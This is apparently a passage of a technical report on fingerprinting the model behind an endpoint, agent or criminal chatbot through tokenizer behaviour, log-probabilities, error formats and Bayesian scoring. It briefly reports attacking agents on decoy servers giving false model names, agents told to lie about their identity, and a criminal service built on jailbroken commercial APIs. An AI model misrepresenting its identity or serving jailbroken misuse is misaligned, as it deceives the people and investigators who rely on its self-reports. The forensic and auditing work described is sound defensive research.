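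Across four harnesses and seven models, the method identified the model 94.1% of the time from ten answers and 99.7% of the time from 30. For Claude Sonnet 5 in the OpenClaw harness, accuracy was only 67.1% with ten answers but rose to 96.5% with 30. OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, which may explain the low ten-answer result. In a separate test with 20 known models and five unknown ones, the method identified the known models 94.7% of the time and rejected the unknown ones 89.9% of the time. The same kind of question should work in a chat window, where the tester can type it directly.

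Signals related to the tokenizer can survive inside an agent too. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) told agents to copy awkward strings exactly into a tool's input. If the input was malformed, a strict program rejected it and returned an error, and the agent tried again. The researchers recorded the first result and the order of any repairs. They tested GPT-4o and five older open models instructed to claim to be GPT-4o. With 50 strings, the method identified the model 96.0% of the time, compared with 29.6% using writing style.

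The first result alone identified 66.8% of models, but it did no better than chance at telling Llama 3 8B from 70B, which share a tokenizer. The order of the repairs separated them with 93.0% accuracy. Two models' failure rates tended to differ more when their tokenizers split a string differently, but the correlation was only moderate (0.54), so tokenization was probably not the only cause. The tester needs to see the tool's input and errors, which is possible if the service lets customers connect their own tools, but not in an ordinary chat window.

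In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy servers to identify the models behind attacking agents. To obtain fake credentials, an agent had to name its model and write short work records. The system used the name if it looked valid and analysed the writing if it didn't. On two decoys, it picked the right model from 15 in 90% to 92% of runs. The names needed checking because agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, and 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When agents were told to lie about their identity, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped identify the model.

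The harness can also alter a test string. Pasquini and colleagues found that Hermes Agent shortens text that looks like a secret key before the model reads it, keeping only the first six and last four characters. Other harnesses remove invisible characters or cut long passages. A tester who didn't know this might blame the tokenizer. Presenting strings as passwords, as Land and Bartolo did, could therefore be a mistake when testing an agent. Testers also need comparison strings of the same length and style.

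### Criminal chatbots

No published investigation seems to have identified the model behind a criminal chatbot from token counts, token boundaries, log-probabilities or under-trained tokens. The known identifications used other evidence. Pasquini and colleagues describe a hacking campaign in which Unit 42, the threat intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, identified DeepSeek and Hermes Agent from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had accidentally exposed. Google linked Xanthorox to jailbroken commercial APIs. Because Google runs Gemini, it could check its own records, which outside testers can't do.

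The experimental results don't fill this gap. Pasquini and colleagues measured accuracy on attacks they staged themselves. White and colleagues used real conversations with suspected scammers, but they could only test whether two conversations came from the same account, and they had no record of which model, if any, wrote the messages.

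## From signals to a named model

Most signals fit more than one explanation. Ox Alpha's token counts, for example, were consistent with any model that uses GLM's tokenizer, and its error codes would fit any model on Z.ai's servers. To name a model, an auditor has to work out how much each result adds to the others and which claim they support together. The auditor also has to plan the tests in advance, because anyone who keeps trying new strings and candidates will eventually find a match.

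### The order of work

1. Write down the question and the candidates, including "none of these".
2. Choose the probe strings, the scoring rule and the cut-off, and save a dated copy.
3. Run the whole procedure on endpoints of known identity, including several hosts of each candidate and an unrelated model.
4. Test the unknown endpoint, and record failed measurements as missing.
5. Repeat the test on another day.
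6. Keep the requests and responses so that others can recalculate the result.
7. Make the narrowest claim that answers the question, and list the explanations that remain.

The list of candidates needs a "none of these" option because a ranking always puts some model first, even when the true model isn't on the list. Parikh's method assigns an unfamiliar model to its nearest relative, and Parikh did not test whether it could reject one. Repeating the test can expose a poor fit if the top match changes between runs. For the endpoint sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash, the top match was Qwen 3.8 27B in the audit and Grok 4.5 in two later runs. For the one sold as Mistral Small 3.2, it was Mistral Small 2603 twice and Mixtral 8x22B once. For the one falsely sold as Maverick, it was Gemma 4 31B every time, and this was the only one of the three endpoints whose model Parikh named.

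A dated record of the plan lets others check that the auditor didn't adjust it afterwards. Chen published a digest of the file containing the frozen cut-off. A digest is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so editing the file changes it. Bruckner registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main run and kept the pilot data out of the final tests. An auditor can revise a plan that fails, but Chen points out that the revised test needs new data.

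Controls show how much endpoints can differ even when they serve the model they claim to. Parikh compared each of the 96 endpoints' answers with those of other hosts of the same model, and 22 endpoints differed by more than chance would explain. Eighteen of those 22 still matched the claimed model better than any other. It also helps if the person scoring the controls doesn't know which model each one is. Parikh assigned random code names to ten models on another host and recorded the guesses before looking at the key. All ten guesses were right with the full set of questions, and eight were right with the best 20.

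To handle missing data, Chen labels each comparison "informative", "uninformative" or "error" and scores only the informative ones. Chen's logs include the time, request, full response and delay, with the access key removed, as well as partial records from interrupted runs. Bruckner also released the identifier of each reply, so any company named in the results can look up the requests in its own records.

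### Combining the evidence

A likelihood ratio is the chance of a result under one explanation divided by its chance under another. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are two results, the odds of candidate A over candidate B are

$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(B \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid B)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid A, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid B, E_1)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before any testing, which can matter as much as the test. Bruckner's check of a claimed identity has an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one cut-off it rejects 7.3% of true claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 endpoints are substitutes. The check would flag about 19 substitutes and 72 genuine endpoints, so only about a fifth of those flagged would be substitutes. The error rate is probably higher when the reference comes from a different host,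 since the AUC then fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

The last fraction includes $E_1$ because the auditor has to judge how likely the second result is given the first. The following example uses invented numbers. Candidates A and B come from the same developer and share a tokenizer, but A is open-weight and B is closed. Candidate C comes from another developer and has a different tokenizer. The auditor finds that the endpoint's token counts match A and B, that its errors have the format used on the servers of A and B's developer, and that its log-probabilities match a trusted copy of A.

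| Invented figures | A | B | C | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of these token counts | 95% | 95% | 0.1% | 20% |
| **Probability after token counts** | 48.3% | 48.3% | <0.1% | 3.4% |
| Chance of this error format | 20% | 90% | 1% | 50% |
| **Probability after error format** | 17.6% | 79.3% | <0.1% | 3.1% |
| Chance of these log-probabilities | 90% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
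| **Probability after log-probabilities** | 94.4% | 4.7% | <0.1% | 0.9% |

The auditor updates the probabilities by multiplying each one by the chance below it and rescaling the row to add up to 100%. The token counts eliminate C but can't separate A from B. The error format favours B, because only the developer serves B, while many companies host A. The log-probabilities then favour A by 90 to 1. Most likely, the developer is serving its own open-weight model. The chance of the error format under "none of these" is as high as 50% because an unlisted model with this tokenizer would often come from the same developer.

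The example treats all the token counts as one result, however many strings the auditor sent. Elstner's test of Ox Alpha used 95. Suppose that A's and C's tokenizers agree on half of all strings. If the 95 matches were independent, their chance under C would be $0.5^{95}$, or about 1 in $4 \times 10^{28}$. But one fault can produce all 95 matches at once. If one gateway in a thousand counts every message with A's tokenizer, the chance that $n$ strings all match under C is

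$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.5^{n}.$$

This is 0.20% for 10 strings, 0.10% for 20 and still 0.10% for 95. The last 75 strings help detect a slightly altered tokenizer, such as a newer edition of the same vocabulary, but they add almost no evidence against C and none for choosing between A and B. A log-probability match or an error format does add evidence, because it comes from a different part of the system.

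Answers to many similar questions can also overstate the evidence. Parikh scores a model by adding up the logarithms of the estimated chance of each answer. If the model gave answer $a$ to question $c$ in $n$ of $N$ earlier samples, and $V$ is the number of different answers from all the models plus one, the estimate is

$$\frac{n + 0.1}{N + 0.1V}.$$

The added 0.1 stops a single new answer from ruling out a model. Suppose one model answered "petrichor" to "Name a smell" in five of eight samples, another never did, and $V$ is 20. The estimates are 0.51 and 0.01, so that answer favours the first model by 51 to 1. On the same 40 answers, counting matches with each model's most common answers picked the right model 76% of the time, and this scoring rule was right far more often.

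The totals are good for ranking models but poor as literal odds. In the audit, Qwen 3.8 27B outscored the claimed model on the suspect DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint by 0.25 per question in natural logarithms. Over 96 questions, that adds up to 24, which would imply odds of more than ten billion to one, yet Grok 4.5 came first on the next run. Parikh instead compared the margin with those of the 92 matching endpoints, where the claimed model led by as little as 0.12 per question, and called the result a near miss. An auditor should likewise calibrate a total by checking how often known endpoints produce one as extreme.

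### A ladder of claims

| Claim | Least evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The endpoint uses this tokenizer | Matching token counts or boundaries on varied strings that rival tokenizers split differently, and a control for altered counts | Who trained the model |
| The model belongs to this line | The tokenizer evidence, plus answers or errors on under-trained tokens that fit this line better than other models with the tokenizer | Which version it is |
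| It is this version | A comparison with reference copies of this version and its neighbours, in which the endpoint is about as close to this version as trusted hosts are to one another | Who runs it |
| This company runs it | An error format or identifier that the company's servers return and other hosts of the same weights don't | Whether a reseller is forwarding the requests |

An auditor can sometimes identify the operator without knowing the model version. The model line is not always easier to identify than the version. Bruckner's method assigned models to their documented families only 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance, because related models can give quite different answers. Confirming one claimed version against a good reference was more reliable.

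An auditor should claim no more than the evidence supports. In the invented example, the auditor could write: "On both test days, the endpoint behaved like model A running on its developer's servers. An unlisted model from the same line remains possible." Bruckner reports mismatches as statistical deviations, without alleging fraud, since an update, lower precision or a cache could also cause them. Bruckner did not contact the companies before publication, whereas Parikh first sent the Maverick finding to the provider and the gateway. Parikh's approach is better when a finding names a substitute, because the operator may have an explanation or records that an outsider can't see.

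### Open or closed weights

A tokenizer match can't show whether a model's weights are open if the developer uses the same tokenizer for its open and closed models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss adds only chat-format tokens to the vocabulary of GPT-4o and o4-mini, so ordinary text should produce the same token counts on all three after the auditor subtracts the overhead. The same should be true of GPT-5, but there seems to be no published confirmation for GPT-6. Parikh's date question was billed as the same number of tokens on GPT-5 and the GPT-6 models, but one short English sentence is too little evidence of a shared tokenizer.

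Google's developer software assigns the Gemma 3 tokenizer to Gemini models from version 2.0 to the preview of Gemini 3 Pro, according to the Docs.rs documentation for *gemini-tokenizer 0.2.0*, an unofficial port of that software. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) also says that Gemma and Gemini share a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives the same vocabulary size for Gemma 4, but the entries could still differ. Google's software doesn't list later models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. An auditor can test those by comparing token counts from Google's countTokens method with counts from Gemma's public tokenizer.

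The best way to separate the open and closed models in each pair is to run the open one locally. The auditor can then compare log-probabilities if the endpoint returns them, or use the rank-based uniformity test if it returns only text. A good fit to the local copy supports the open model, but a hidden prompt can cause a poor fit even when the endpoint is running that model. The auditor should therefore also compare the endpoint with the closed model through the developer's API. The hidden dimension could rule out some candidates, but few APIs still let auditors measure it.

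Image support and knowledge cut-offs can also help identify a model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss only on text, so an endpoint that can describe a new image in detail must be using another model, at least for the image. This test is less useful for Gemma 4 and Gemini, which both accept images. OpenAI states that gpt-oss has a knowledge cut-off of June 2024, so reliable knowledge of obscure later events would count against it if the auditor can rule out retrieval.

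A match at the family level may not show whether the weights are open either. Google built Gemma 4 from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, according to the Gemma 4 announcement on the vLLM blog, and Parikh's list puts both under the family label "gemini", so telling them apart requires a match to the exact model. In the Maverick case, Gemma 4 31B ranked above all eight Gemini models on Parikh's list, which was better evidence of an open model than the token counts were.

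Even a certain match to an open-weight model doesn't show where the model is running. The Hugging Face page *GLM-5.2-FP8* explains that GLM-5.2 is available both as a download and through Z.ai's API. A criminal service could run the weights on its own hardware or pay a host, and the model's answers might be identical. Investigators need to know whether there is a host, because only a host can close the service's account.

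Error formats and identifiers can point to a hosted API, as Z.ai's error codes did for Ox Alpha, unless the operator rewrites them. A stronger test is to send a unique random string and ask the suspected host to search for it in its records from the time of the request. A match would show that the request reached that host. A failed search rules out only that host, and only if its records are complete. To prove that a model runs on private hardware, investigators would normally need evidence from inside the operation, such as server logs or a seized machine with the weights on it.

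### Models built on another developer's base

Many companies now train another developer's open-weight model further. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes how Writer did this with GLM-5.2. Writer kept the model's architecture, its hidden dimension of 6,144 and its vocabulary of 154,880 tokens, and trained the weights on examples of multi-step tasks involving tools. To keep the model close to its base, Writer used a low learning rate and penalized it for giving the example tokens very different probabilities from those of a frozen copy of GLM-5.2.

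An auditor who compared Palmyra x6 with GLM-5.2 should therefore expect results like these, though they are predictions and not measurements:

| Signal | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Token counts | The same, after removing any hidden text |
| Hidden dimension | The same |
| Errors on under-trained tokens | Mostly the same |
| Log-probabilities | Similar, but with consistent differences |
| Logit space | Slightly different, because the training also updated the final matrix |
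| Error messages | Those of whoever runs the server |

The tokenizer of Palmyra x6 would point to the model's GLM ancestry but not to Writer, which sells it. Small differences from GLM-5.2's log-probabilities wouldn't identify Writer either, since lower precision or a hidden prompt could cause them on an endpoint serving the original GLM-5.2. To name Palmyra x6, the auditor would need a reference copy from Writer and would have to show that the endpoint was closer to that copy than to GLM-5.2. Without the copy, the auditor could defend only the claim that the endpoint runs GLM-5.2 or a model derived from it.

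The evidence linking Palmyra X5, the earlier model, to Qwen3 235B is less complete, because it rests on similar one-word answers. In Parikh's test, Qwen3 led the next candidate by 2.3 natural-log units per question. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer says it trained Palmyra X5 on public, licensed and model-generated data, which neither names a base model nor rules one out. A simple next step would be to compare Palmyra X5's token counts with those from Qwen3's tokenizer. A match would add separate evidence of a connection, while a mismatch would mean Writer had at least changed the tokenizer.

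Further training can also hide a model's ancestry, though it doesn't always. Bruckner found that Cogito v2.1, trained from a DeepSeek V3 base, still gave answers closest to those of three DeepSeek models. But NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which derives from Llama 3.3, gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. If NVIDIA kept Llama's tokenizer, token counts would still point to Llama.

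Two models can share a vocabulary even if neither model's weights came from the other. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that OLMo 2 and Llama 3 both based their vocabularies on the one for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has never released. To claim descent from a particular model, an auditor needs evidence that depends on the weights, or a statement from the developer like the one in Writer's report on Palmyra x6.
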